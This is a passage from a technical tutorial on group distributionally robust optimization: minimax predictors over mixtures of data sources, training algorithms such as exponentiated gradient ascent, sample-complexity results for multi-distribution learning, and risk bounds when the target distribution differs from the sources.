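Now let the probability of class 1 be 0.9 at source 1 and 0.2 at source 2, again with a single input. Under a mixture with weight $q$ on source 1, the probability of class 1 is $0.2+0.7q$, which equals 1/2 when $q=3/7$. The minimax rule therefore predicts 1/2.

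| Prediction | Best predictor for | Risk at source 1 | Risk at source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Source 1 | 0.33 | 1.86 |
| 0.55 | Equal weights | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Weights 3/7 and 4/7 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | Source 2 | 1.47 | 0.50 |

Giving both sources equal weight, a common remedy when one has far more data than the other, comes close to the minimax rule but leaves source 2 with the higher risk. Moving a little weight from source 1 to source 2 lowers the prediction until the two risks are equal.

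The weights are uneven because source 2 is noisier. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) splits each group's risk into the lowest achievable risk for that group and a penalty for the distance between $f$ and the group's best predictor. Under log loss, the penalty is a KL divergence. For the prediction of 1/2, the split is $0.33+0.37$ at source 1 and $0.50+0.19$ at source 2. Source 2 has more unavoidable risk, which leaves less room for the penalty, so the rule has to stay closer to source 2's best predictor.

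In both examples the rule predicts 1/2, which has a loss of $\log 2$ whatever the outcome. Someone could make the same prediction without seeing any data, but it is minimax optimal when the sources disagree about which class is more likely and the input doesn't help identify the source.

### The hardest mixture to predict

In larger problems it helps to look for $q^*$ first. Write $m(q)$ for the lowest risk that any predictor can reach on the mixture $q$:

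$$m(q)=\min_f \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l R_l(f).$$

The least favourable mixture maximises $m$. For a fixed predictor, the risk is linear in $q$. Since $m$ is the minimum of these linear functions over predictors, it is concave, so every local maximum is global. The search is over only $L$ weights, however complicated the predictors are.

Thudi and Maddison apply this idea to very flexible models, which they represent by the set of all functions whose outputs stay within some bound. This set is convex, but it is not compact under the usual measures of distance between functions, and textbook minimax theorems often require the predictor's set to be compact. Thudi and Maddison instead use a theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958, which requires only one player's set to be compact when the game is convex for one player and concave for the other. Here that is the set of mixtures, which is compact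 because there are finitely many sources.

Thudi and Maddison's theorem assumes that the loss is continuous, bounded and convex in the prediction. Under these assumptions, if some mixture maximises $m$, then at least one of the best predictors for that mixture solves Group DRO. Log loss is unbounded, because it is infinite when an outcome with a predicted probability of zero occurs, but it becomes bounded if all predicted probabilities must exceed some small positive number. Thudi and Maddison also assume that the set of predictors contains each source's best predictor. The two-class example from Mohri and colleagues violates this assumption under that restriction, because source 1's best predictor gives class 0 a probability of zero. The direct check confirmed that the minimax rule is still 1/2.

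For the two most common losses, $m(q)$ has a familiar form. Under log loss (also called cross-entropy), it is the expected *conditional entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome remains once the inputs are known:

$$m(q)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_q}\Big[-\sum_y P_q(y\mid X)\log P_q(y\mid X)\Big].$$

Under squared error it is the expected conditional variance:

$$m(q)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_q}\big[\mathrm{Var}_q(Y\mid X)\big].$$

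The adversary thus picks the mixture whose outcomes are least predictable from the inputs. Noisy sources raise $m$, and so does disagreement between sources, because someone who sees only a chart can't be sure which hospital's rule applies. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the two sources' own lowest risks, weighted by 3/7 and 4/7, average 0.43. The mixture's lowest risk is 0.69, and the additional 0.27 comes from disagreement between the sources.

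The link between entropy and worst cases is older than Group DRO. Under the maximum entropy principle, a long-standing and disputed rule of inference, someone who knows only that a distribution belongs to some set should act as if it were the member with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid credit Flemming Topsøe with showing in 1979 that, under log loss, following this principle minimises the worst-case expected loss. They extend the result to other losses by using the lowest attainable expected loss as a generalised entropy. They take no position on whether people should follow the principle, and they note that minimax methods have problems too.

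In Thudi and Maddison's illustrations, the input is uniform between 0 and 1. At source 1 the probability of class 1 falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve, and at source 2 it rises from 0 to 1 along the mirror image. The even mixture has a probability of 1/2 at every input, so the minimax rule does not depend on the input, although the input is informative at both sources. When they shifted the second curve sideways, no mixture gave 1/2 everywhere. The rule's predictions were closer to 1/2 than either source's probabilities, but they still depended on the input.

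Another experiment used regression with three sources, where the outcome at each source is an exact function of the input. The outcome is always 0.1 at one source and always 0.8 at another, and at the third it follows a cosine curve between 0.3 and 0.7. The rule predicts 0.45, the average of the two constants. Its squared error is 0.1225 at each of those two sources and 0.0225 at the third, which gets no weight.

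### Combining the sources' own predictors

Once $q^*$ is known, one can train a new model on data with those weights. Under log loss or squared error there is another way. Let $f_l$ be the best predictor for source $l$, which outputs class probabilities under log loss and the expected outcome under squared error. Recall that the best predictor for a mixture weights each $f_l(x)$ by the probability that a record with input $x$ came from source $l$:

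$$f_q(x)=\frac{\sum_{l} q_l\,p_l(x)\,f_l(x)}{\sum_{k} q_k\,p_k(x)},$$

If all the sources have the same input distribution, the densities cancel and this becomes the fixed average $\sum_l q_l f_l(x)$.

The formula works because a mixture's probabilities and mean are averages of its sources' probabilities and means. It would fail for absolute error, where the best prediction is the median, because a mixture's median isn't generally the same average of its sources' medians.

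Adding an input to the earlier example, where class 1 has probability 0.9 at source 1 and 0.2 at source 2, shows the effect of covariate shift. The input is A for 75% of the records at source 1 and 25% at source 2, and B for the rest. Within each source the input is independent of the class, but it helps identify the source. The least favourable mixture has a weight of about 0.38 on source 1. The formula gives a probability of about 0.65 for records with A and 0.32 for records with B, and the risk is about 0.63 at both sources, down from 0.69 without the input. The fixed average with the same weights would give 0.47 for every record and raise the risk at source 1 to about 0.75.

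Covariate shift therefore makes the minimax problem easier here, but the formula becomes harder to use because it requires the input densities. Thudi and Maddison acknowledge that estimating them often takes a great deal of data when there are many inputs.

The formula also leaves the prediction undefined for inputs that never occur under the least favourable mixture. Suppose only one hospital treats children, and the least favourable mixture gives that hospital zero weight. The mixture then contains no children, so the numerator and denominator are both zero for a child's chart. Predictions for children therefore don't affect the mixture's risk, but a Group DRO solution must still keep that hospital's risk at or below $V$. Using the hospital's own predictor for children would be sensible.

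### When no reweighting works

The results so far suggest a shortcut, which is to find the right weights and then train an ordinary model on the reweighted data. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters, and if the sets of parameters and distributions are both convex and compact. Linear and logistic regression with bounded coefficients meet these conditions, but neural networks don't because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

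The counterexample has two records, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The Group DRO solution $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Minimising any weighted average of the two losses instead gives $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, each with a worst-case loss of 1. The following simplified numbers show how this can happen.

| Parameter | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Weighted loss |
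|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1 | $w_2$ |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1 | 0 | $w_1$ |

The weights sum to one, so the smaller of them is at most 0.5, and $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ always has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$. In the game, the learner's loss is 0.6 when it moves first but at most 0.5 when it moves second. The minimax theorem therefore fails, and so does the conclusion that $f^*$ is the best predictor for some mixture.

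Słowik and Bottou prove a weaker result: if the risks are differentiable, every local minimum of the Group DRO problem is a stationary point of the risk on some mixture, meaning that the gradient of that risk is zero there. If no mixture's risk had a zero gradient at a point, some small change in the parameters would lower every source's risk at once, so the point would not be a local minimum of the worst-case risk.

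However, a stationary point can be a maximum. Their example has a single parameter $w$ and two sources with losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny multiple of $w^2$ added. The larger loss is lowest at $w=0$, where both are about 0.76, but $w=0$ is a local maximum of the average loss. At $w=3$ one loss is close to 1 and the other close to $-1$, so the average is near zero. As the weight on one source increases, the minimiser of the weighted loss jumps from one side of zero to the other without landing on zero.

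Słowik and Bottou doubt that this often happens in large networks. Their example needs a loss surface that curves markedly downwards, but in experiments the surface along a network's training path is nearly flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few. They call it a safe bet that extra parameters often fix the problem, though they admit that nobody understands these surfaces well. Their guess is reasonable, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular network.

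Sagawa and colleagues object that even where good weights exist, finding them is no easier than solving Group DRO itself, because the weights depend on the robust solution. They add that common choices such as inverse group size are only heuristics. Thudi and Maddison's result weakens the first objection for flexible models under log loss or squared error, because the weights can then be found by solving a concave problem that requires only each source's own predictor and input density.

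### Averaging predictions or tossing a coin

The counterexample depends on what the learner may choose. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two parameter settings of a neural network, averaging them gives a third network, whose predictions may be very different from the average of the first two networks' predictions. But the learner could keep both networks and average their predictions instead. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as log loss and squared error are, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the two losses. In the table above, this average is at most 0.5 on each record, below the supposedly optimal 0.6.

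Thudi and Maddison avoid the counterexample by working with functions instead of parameters. A neural network's risk is not convex in its parameters, but it is convex in the function the network computes. If the learner may choose any bounded function, it can choose the averaged predictor, and the minimax theorem holds again. The argument assumes that training can find the best function for a given mixture. A small network, or one that training leaves far from its best fit, may still behave like the counterexample.

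The other remedy is to choose a predictor at random. If the learner tosses a fair coin between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the expected loss is 0.5 on each record. The learner then chooses a probability distribution over predictors. These distributions form a convex set, and the expected risk is linear in the distribution, so the convexity conditions hold for any loss, including the error rate. When every patient returns at hospital 1 and none at hospital 2, either fixed answer has a 100% error rate at one of the hospitals, while tossing a coin for each patient gives an expected error rate of 50% at both.

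Under the error rate, however, knowing the least favourable mixture may not be enough to find the minimax rule. In that example, the least favourable mixture is the even one, on which always answering "returns" and tossing a fair coin are both wrong half of the time. Both are best predictors for the mixture, but only the fair coin is minimax. Grünwald and Dawid give an equivalent example and conclude that maximising entropy does not help there. Log loss and squared error mostly avoid this problem, because the best prediction is unique for every input that occurs in the mixture.

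A hospital may not want a patient's treatment to depend on a random draw. If the loss is convex, it can average the predictions instead without increasing the expected loss, but for the error rate there may be no easy way to remove the randomness. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) studies algorithms that learn a single randomised classifier for several distributions. It proves that converting this classifier into a deterministic one is computationally hard in general, even when ERM is easy, but identifies a structural condition that makes an efficient conversion possible.

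Requiring a single deterministic predictor can also increase the amount of data needed. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that outputs a randomised predictor and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case risk over $L$ sources. It needs roughly $(d+L)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how rich the class of predictors is. For some problems, any algorithm that must output one predictor from the class needs at least on the order of $dL/\varepsilon^2$ samples. With $d=50$ and $L=20$, $d+L$ is 70 and $dL$ is 1,000.

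## How is the rule learned from finite samples?

Each source supplies only a finite sample from its distribution $P_l$, so training replaces the true risk $R_l(f)$ with the average loss on that sample. An algorithm must then find a predictor that makes the largest of these averages across sources as small as possible. The predictor's true worst-case risk may still be higher than this largest average.

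### Moving the model and the weights together

The standard algorithm, from Sagawa and colleagues, lets both players in the game move a little at a time. The learner holds the model's parameters $\theta$ and the adversary holds the mixture weights $q$. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a source $l$ at random, with equal probabilities, and draw one record from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss on that record and multiply $q_l$ by $\exp(\eta_q\cdot\mathrm{loss})$.
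3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the source's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_l\,\nabla\mathrm{loss}$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. The objective $\sum_l q_l R_l$ changes with $q_l$ at the rate $R_l$, so the loss on a record from source $l$ estimates how much the adversary would gain by putting more weight there. Because the updates multiply the weights, a source's weight grows exponentially with the total loss recorded there. No weight reaches zero, so a source that was easy early in training can regain weight later. This method is called *exponentiated gradient ascent*.

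In the earlier example with no useful input, class 1 has probability 0.9 at source 1 and 0.2 at source 2. The minimax rule predicts 1/2, and the least favourable weights are 3/7 and 4/7. The model here has one parameter and predicts the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so the gradient of log loss is the prediction minus the outcome. Training starts from a prediction of 0.8 and equal weights, with $\eta_q=0.5$ and $\eta_\theta=1$.

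| Step | Record drawn | Loss | New weights | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source 2, class 0 | 1.61 | 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Source 1, class 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Source 2, class 0 | 1.27 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the first step, the loss of 1.61 multiplies source 2's weight by $e^{0.80}$, or 2.24, and renormalising brings the weight to 0.69. The gradient is 0.8, so $\theta$ falls by $0.69\times0.8=0.55$. The model fits the second record well, so that record changes the weights and the prediction only slightly.

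After three steps the prediction is closer to 1/2, but source 2's weight has already passed 4/7. That weight tends to keep rising while source 2 has the higher risk, which lasts until the prediction drops below 1/2. Then source 1's weight starts to rise. The model and the weights tend to circle the solution instead of settling on it, so the guarantee below applies to the average of $\theta$ over all the steps.

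An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they adjusted the group weights gradually instead. Their method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, because both spend most of their running time computing losses and gradients.

### What convexity buys

Suppose the loss is convex in $\theta$, and the loss, its slope and the parameters all stay within the bounds $B_\ell$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\Theta$. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

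$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_l R_l(\bar\theta)\Big]-V\ \le\ 2L\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log L)}{T}}.$$

The error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound applies to the true risks only if every step uses a fresh record. If the algorithm goes through a fixed dataset many times, the same proof bounds the worst average loss on that dataset. Bounding the difference between this loss and the true risk requires a separate argument.

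Averaging helps because, under convexity, the risk of averaged parameters is at most the average of the risks. This inequality does not hold for neural networks. In their comparison of training methods, Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from the pass through the data with the best worst-group validation accuracy, a sensible choice that their theorem does not cover.

There is little theory for non-convex models. General methods guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, which can be far from the best model. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger guarantee for a single neuron, which applies a known function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, to a weighted sum of the inputs. Even with one source and squared error, finding weights whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible is NP-hard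 if the inputs can have any distribution. They therefore assume that the inputs rarely take extreme values and vary enough in every direction.

With about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records from each source, where $d$ is the number of inputs, the algorithm finds weights whose squared distance from the best ones is at most $C$ times the best worst-case risk, plus $\varepsilon$. More data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but not the first term, and $C$ is larger than one. The guarantee is therefore strong only when some neuron fits every source closely. It does not extend to a network with millions of neurons.

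### How many records the optimisation needs

The factor $L$ in front of the square root above greatly increases the number of samples needed. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) trace it to drawing one source at random in each step. An unbiased estimate of all $L$ risks from one record has to be zero for the sources not drawn and $L$ times the loss for the source drawn, so it varies widely from step to step.

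Their simplest remedy is to draw one record from every source in each round and update all the weights at once. This is a form of *stochastic mirror descent*, in which each update minimises a linear estimate of the objective plus a penalty for moving far from the current point. With a relative-entropy penalty on the weights, the update takes the exponential form of step 2. The factor $L$ disappears from the error bound. Each round uses $L$ records, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

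$$\frac{L\log L}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records, compared with $L^2\log L/\varepsilon^2$ for the original algorithm. With 20 sources, a target error of 0.1 and every constant in the two bounds set to one, the guarantees require about 320,000 and 6.4 million records. Both are upper bounds, and training may need far fewer.

Zhang and colleagues also give a version that uses one record per round and needs the same total number of records. It draws the source according to the current weights $q$, so the hardest sources supply most of the data and the model's gradient needs no reweighting. The adversary now sees a payoff only for the source just drawn, which makes its task a *multi-armed bandit* problem. To estimate a source's payoff, the algorithm divides by the probability of drawing that source plus a small constant. The constant introduces a slight bias but stops rarely drawn sources from producing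 huge estimates.

Zhang and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $L/\varepsilon^2$, so no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a factor of order $\log L$. Roughly, detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ in a source's risk takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, and a learner that skips a source may miss the one on which its predictor does worst.

### Learning from a rich set of classifiers

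Those rates assume a convex loss and treat the size of the model as a constant. Theorists study the same worst-case objective for classifiers, with the error rate as the loss, under the name *multi-distribution learning*. They measure the richness of a set of classifiers by its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of records that the set can label in every possible way. For example, straight-line boundaries in two dimensions have $d=3$.

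Learning from one source takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records. In *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked whether an algorithm could learn from $L$ sources with about $(d+L)/\varepsilon^2$ records, which was the best known lower bound. The best upper bound at the time had an extra term, the smaller of $dL/\varepsilon$ and $d/\varepsilon^4$. With $d=L=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lower bound is 200,000 records and the extra term is ten million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

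Two papers closed the gap in December 2023. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) matches the lower bound up to a slowly growing factor, and concludes that learning from many distributions takes no more data than learning from one. That conclusion is fair when $d$ is at least as large as $L$. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, which produces the randomised predictor discussed earlier, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm needs only a routine for ERM, whereas the other paper's algorithm can take exponential time even with such a routine.

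Both results let the learner decide during training which source to sample next. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) study how much of the saving depends on this adaptivity. The best known methods that fix every sample size in advance need about $dL/\varepsilon^2$ records, roughly as many as learning each source separately.

A simplified version of one of their constructions shows why. Suppose there are 100 sources, of which 89 need 100 records each, ten need 1,000 each and one needs 10,000. The learner does not know how many records each source needs, and records from one source give no information about another.

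| Rounds of sampling | Plan | Total records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 from every source | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 from every source, then 10,000 from the one still unsolved | 110,000 |
| 3 | 100 from every source, 1,000 from the 11 still unsolved, then 10,000 from the last | 31,000 |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a few rounds of sampling give most of the possible reduction in sample size when some classifier is perfect on every source. When no classifier is, they reach the optimal total sample size in about $\sqrt{L}$ rounds, and they give evidence that existing techniques cannot reduce this to a few rounds. Sampling in rounds is difficult with hospitals because the records usually exist before training starts. A fixed archive can replace sampling on demand only if each hospital has as many records as would be needed if it were the hardest source.

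The most recent results concern cases between perfect labels and arbitrary ones. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume that one classifier is the best possible at every source and that each label disagrees with it with a probability safely below one half. With a single source, this assumption reduces the requirement from $d/\varepsilon^2$ to about $d/\varepsilon$. With $L$ sources and a noise rate of 25%, they prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

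$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+L\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

The second term is the number of records needed to test the classifier on each source. The algorithm trains on an even mixture of the sources, and a classifier that is good on average over the mixture must be good on at least half of them. The algorithm tests the classifier on each source to find which ones, sets those aside and repeats with the rest. Distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 10,000 records per source. The only way to avoid testing on a source is to learn the best classifier for it directly, which takes $d/\varepsilon$ records.

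For 20 sources and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a class with $d=1{,}000$ needs about 300,000 records, compared with two million for learning each source separately. With $d=50$ this advantage disappears, because learning a source takes fewer records than testing on it. The lower bound holds even if each source can have its own classifier, so it also applies to Group DRO, which must use one classifier for all sources. Matching the lowest error rate at each source, which amounts to controlling worst-case regret, adds a term of order $L\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$.

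Choosing which records to label can reduce the number of labels needed. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for this, but its bound still contains a term $L\nu/\varepsilon^2$, where $\nu$ is the lowest achievable worst-case error rate. This term seems to come from the same need to check every source, and it disappears only if some classifier makes no mistakes on any source.

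### Why the smallest source limits the guarantee

With a fixed dataset, the number of records differs from source to source. Mohri and colleagues bound the difference between the true risk of a predictor on a mixture, $R_q(f)$, and its risk $\hat R_q(f)$ on the same mixture of the samples. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every predictor and every mixture,

$$R_q(f)\ \le\ \hat R_q(f)+\text{complexity}+M\sqrt{\frac{s(q)}{2n}\log\frac{N}{\delta}},\qquad s(q)=n\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{q_l^2}{n_l}.$$

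Here $N$ is the number of points in a fine grid over the simplex, and the formula omits a small term for the grid's spacing. The complexity term is larger for richer models. The *skewness* $s(q)$ equals one when the weights match the sample proportions $n_l/n$ and rises as the weights move away from them. It appears in the formula because each record from source $l$ has weight $q_l/n_l$ in the estimate, so a single record can change the estimate a lot when its source has few records but a large weight.

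Dividing $n$ by the skewness gives an effective number of records. The calculation for the two Dutch training hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad, is as follows.

| Mixture | Skewness | Effective number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled proportions | 1 | 29,509 |
| Half from each hospital | 1.11 | 26,562 |
| Maasstad alone | 2.92 | 10,092 |

Group DRO allows every mixture, including the one that puts all its weight on the smallest source. The largest skewness is therefore $n$ divided by the smallest $n_l$, and the margin of error falls as one over the square root of the smallest sample size. Adding a third hospital with 200 patients would make that margin about seven times as wide, however many records the other two supplied.

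Zhang and colleagues object that a bound set by the smallest sample is too loose for the other sources. They multiply each source's risk by a factor that depends on its sample size, and in each round they draw a batch from every source, with batch sizes proportional to the sources' numbers of records. Under suitable conditions, the excess risk at source $l$ is then of order $(1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_l})\log L$. With $n_{\min}=200$, ignoring the logarithm and constants, this is 0.012 for a source of OLVG's size, compared with 0.071 from the smallest sample alone. The improvement is useful, but it comes from a different objective and does not tighten the bound for the small hospital. If that hospital is the worst case, its 200 records still determine how precisely anyone can estimate the worst-case risk.

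The bound has also inspired two remedies, which treat small sources in opposite ways. Mohri and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the skewness from the adversary's objective, which discourages heavy weights on small sources. This gives up some protection against mixtures whose loss is estimated from little data. Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_l}$ to each source's average loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune. This puts more weight on small sources, where a neural network is most likely to overfit. It keeps every mixture and tries to correct for the training loss being lower than the true loss. Someone who cares about the small hospital's patients has reason to prefer Sagawa and colleagues' method.

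### Uncertainty within each source

In training, the uncertainty set consists of mixtures of the sources' empirical distributions. Its corners are therefore estimates of the true source distributions, which may lie outside the set.

In the earlier example, the hospitals have return rates of 4% and 12%, and here the charts are ignored. If hospital 2 has supplied only 200 records, 16 of which are returns, its estimated rate is 8%. A sample with 16 or fewer returns would occur roughly one time in twenty. If hospital 1's rate is estimated correctly, the empirical mixtures have return rates between 4% and 8%, and Group DRO predicts 8% for everyone. Its worst-case log loss appears to be 0.28, but its true risk at hospital 2 is 0.38, so the guarantee over mixtures fails here even when the target is one of the sources.

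Konti and colleagues respond by placing a Wasserstein ball around each source's sample and allowing all mixtures of distributions from those balls. The learner now faces an adversary who chooses both the mixture weights and a distribution within each ball:

$$\min_f\ \max_q\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l \sup_{P\in\mathcal{B}_l}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}_l$ is the ball for source $l$. Searching over all the distributions in a ball is impractical for a neural network, so they replace the radius with a price $\gamma$ for moving probability. The inner problem then splits into one small problem per record: find the nearby point where the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost of the move is highest. If the cost is the squared distance, $\gamma=3$ and the loss rises with a slope of 0.6, the best move is 0.1, which adds 0.06 to the loss at a cost of 0.03.

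Each iteration moves every record uphill in this way by a few gradient steps. It then increases each source's weight exponentially with its resulting loss and takes a weighted gradient step on the model. Ordinary Group DRO also performs these last two operations, so only moving the records adds computation.

*Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for this kind of set. If every ball contains its true source, the enlarged set contains every true mixture, so the worst-case risk found in training is an upper bound on the risk at any such target. The bound exceeds the true risk by at most a constant times $2r+\delta$, where $r$ is the largest radius and $\delta$ is the largest distance between two sources. More records allow smaller radii but do not reduce $\delta$, which reflects real differences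 between the sources.

Every ball has to contain the true distribution of its source. If there are 20 independent sources and each ball has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is only 36%, although Liu and colleagues obtain a better figure when the sources are close to one another. Dimension is a worse problem. In the general bound that they quote, the radius needed for a fixed level of confidence shrinks as $n_l^{-1/m}$ when the dimension $m$ is large. The Dutch records have 52 features and an outcome, so $m = 53$ and halving the radius would take $2^{53}$ times as many patients.

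In practice, then, people have to choose the radii another way. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, start from a method that makes each group's radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_l}$ and tunes a single constant by trial and error. They instead learn a separate radius for each group by minimising the worst group's loss on validation data while training the model's last layer on the remaining data. This avoids a large search, but it requires setting aside validation records from every group, and the smallest group has the fewest to spare.

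### When records cannot leave their source

In federated learning, communication between the clients and the server is the bottleneck. The algorithm of Mohri and colleagues takes a gradient step on the weights, then moves them to the nearest point in the allowed set. Every client must take part in every round, and each client can take only one step between messages.

Liu and colleagues relax both requirements. Their server picks a few clients with probabilities given by the current weights, each client takes several steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models. To update the weights, the server sends a model from a randomly chosen moment in the round to another random group of clients, which report their losses.

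The clients' models drift apart between rounds of communication, which slows the proven rate from about $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-3/8}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. These rates exclude the error from solving the inner problems approximately. Halving the optimisation error takes 6.3 times as many steps, rather than four times as many. In return, each client takes five steps per round, so a run of a million steps needs about 200,000 rounds.

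## What does Group DRO guarantee when the target differs from every source?

Leave the errors of sampling and optimisation aside, and suppose that training has found $f^*$ exactly. If the target $Q$ is a mixture of the sources with weights $q$, then

$$R_Q(f^*)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}q_l\,R_l(f^*)\ \le\ V,$$

whatever the weights are, and nobody has to know them. No other predictor in the class has a lower worst-case risk over the mixtures. The bound is also tight, because the worst mixture is a single source and $f^*$ has a risk of exactly $V$ there.

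But $V$ is only an upper bound on the loss. In the earlier example with return rates of 4% and 12%, Group DRO's log loss at hospital 1 is 0.21, well under the bound of 0.37, but predicting the true 4% there would lower it to 0.17. The guarantee does not limit this gap between $f^*$ and the best predictor for $Q$.

The guarantee also allows $f^*$ to rely on a relation between inputs and outcomes that doesn't hold everywhere. If a feature predicts the outcome well at every source, $f^*$ may use it even if its reliability varies across sources. At a target outside the set of mixtures, the same feature may be misleading, and $V$ no longer bounds the risk of $f^*$.

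### Targets near the set

A weaker bound still holds if the target is close to some mixture. The *total variation distance* between two distributions, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same record.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and $B$, and let $g$ be the loss of $f^*$ divided by $B$, so that $g$ lies between 0 and 1. The average of $g$ under a distribution $P$ is $\int_0^1 P(g>t)\,dt$. For each $t$, "$g$ exceeds $t$" is an event, so its probability under $Q$ differs from its probability under $P$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)$, and the two averages therefore differ by no more than that. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states this standard lemma. Multiplying by $B$ gives, for every mixture $P$,

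$$R_Q(f^*)\ \le\ R_P(f^*)+B\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\ \le\ V+B\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P).$$

The mixture closest to $Q$ gives the best bound:

$$R_Q(f^*)\ \le\ V+B\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\mathrm{TV}(Q,P).$$

For the error rate, $B=1$. For log loss, $B$ is about 4.6 if every predicted probability lies between 1% and 99%. A target at distance 0.1 could then add 0.46 to the bound, which is more than $V$ in the hospital example.

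*Beyond Rational Illusion* also uses the lemma to show that a classifier optimal for $P$ has an error rate on $Q$ at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)$ above the lowest attainable there. When the minimax theorem holds, $f^*$ is a best predictor for the least favourable mixture, so its regret on $Q$ is at most $2B$ times the distance from $Q$ to that mixture. This bound does compare the risk of $f^*$ with the best risk on $Q$, but it depends on the distance to the least favourable mixture, which can be large even when $Q$ is inside the set.

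The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) warns that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. It grows quickly with the number of features. The distance is 0.08 when one normally distributed feature shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation, and 0.53 when 52 such features, all independent, each shift by that much. A bound of $V+0.53$ on an error rate is close to useless. Users of group DRO also have no target data from which to estimate the distance, so they have to argue for a value from knowledge of the two populations.

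### Other ways to measure the distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, work with the ratio of the target's density to a mixture's density. In the simplest version, if no record is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q$ as under some mixture, then $R_Q(f^*)\le cV$. The general version replaces the largest ratio with an average of order $\alpha>1$:

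$$R_Q(f^*)\ \le\ \big(d_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)\,V\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}B^{\frac{1}{\alpha}},\qquad d_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)=\Big[\sum_z \frac{Q(z)^{\alpha}}{P(z)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

The proof is stated for sources that share one labelling function, but it is an application of Hölder's inequality and works equally well for joint distributions of inputs and outcomes.

When $V$ is small, a bound that multiplies it is much better than one that adds to it. With a minimax error rate of 1% and a largest ratio of 3, the target's error rate is at most 3%. The total variation distance could then be as high as 2/3, and adding it to $V$ would give a bound of 68%. But the ratio is infinite if the target has records that no source could produce. Mansour and colleagues show that their bound is nearly tight by constructing a target that raises the probability of every record the predictor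 gets wrong by the same factor and lowers the rest to compensate.

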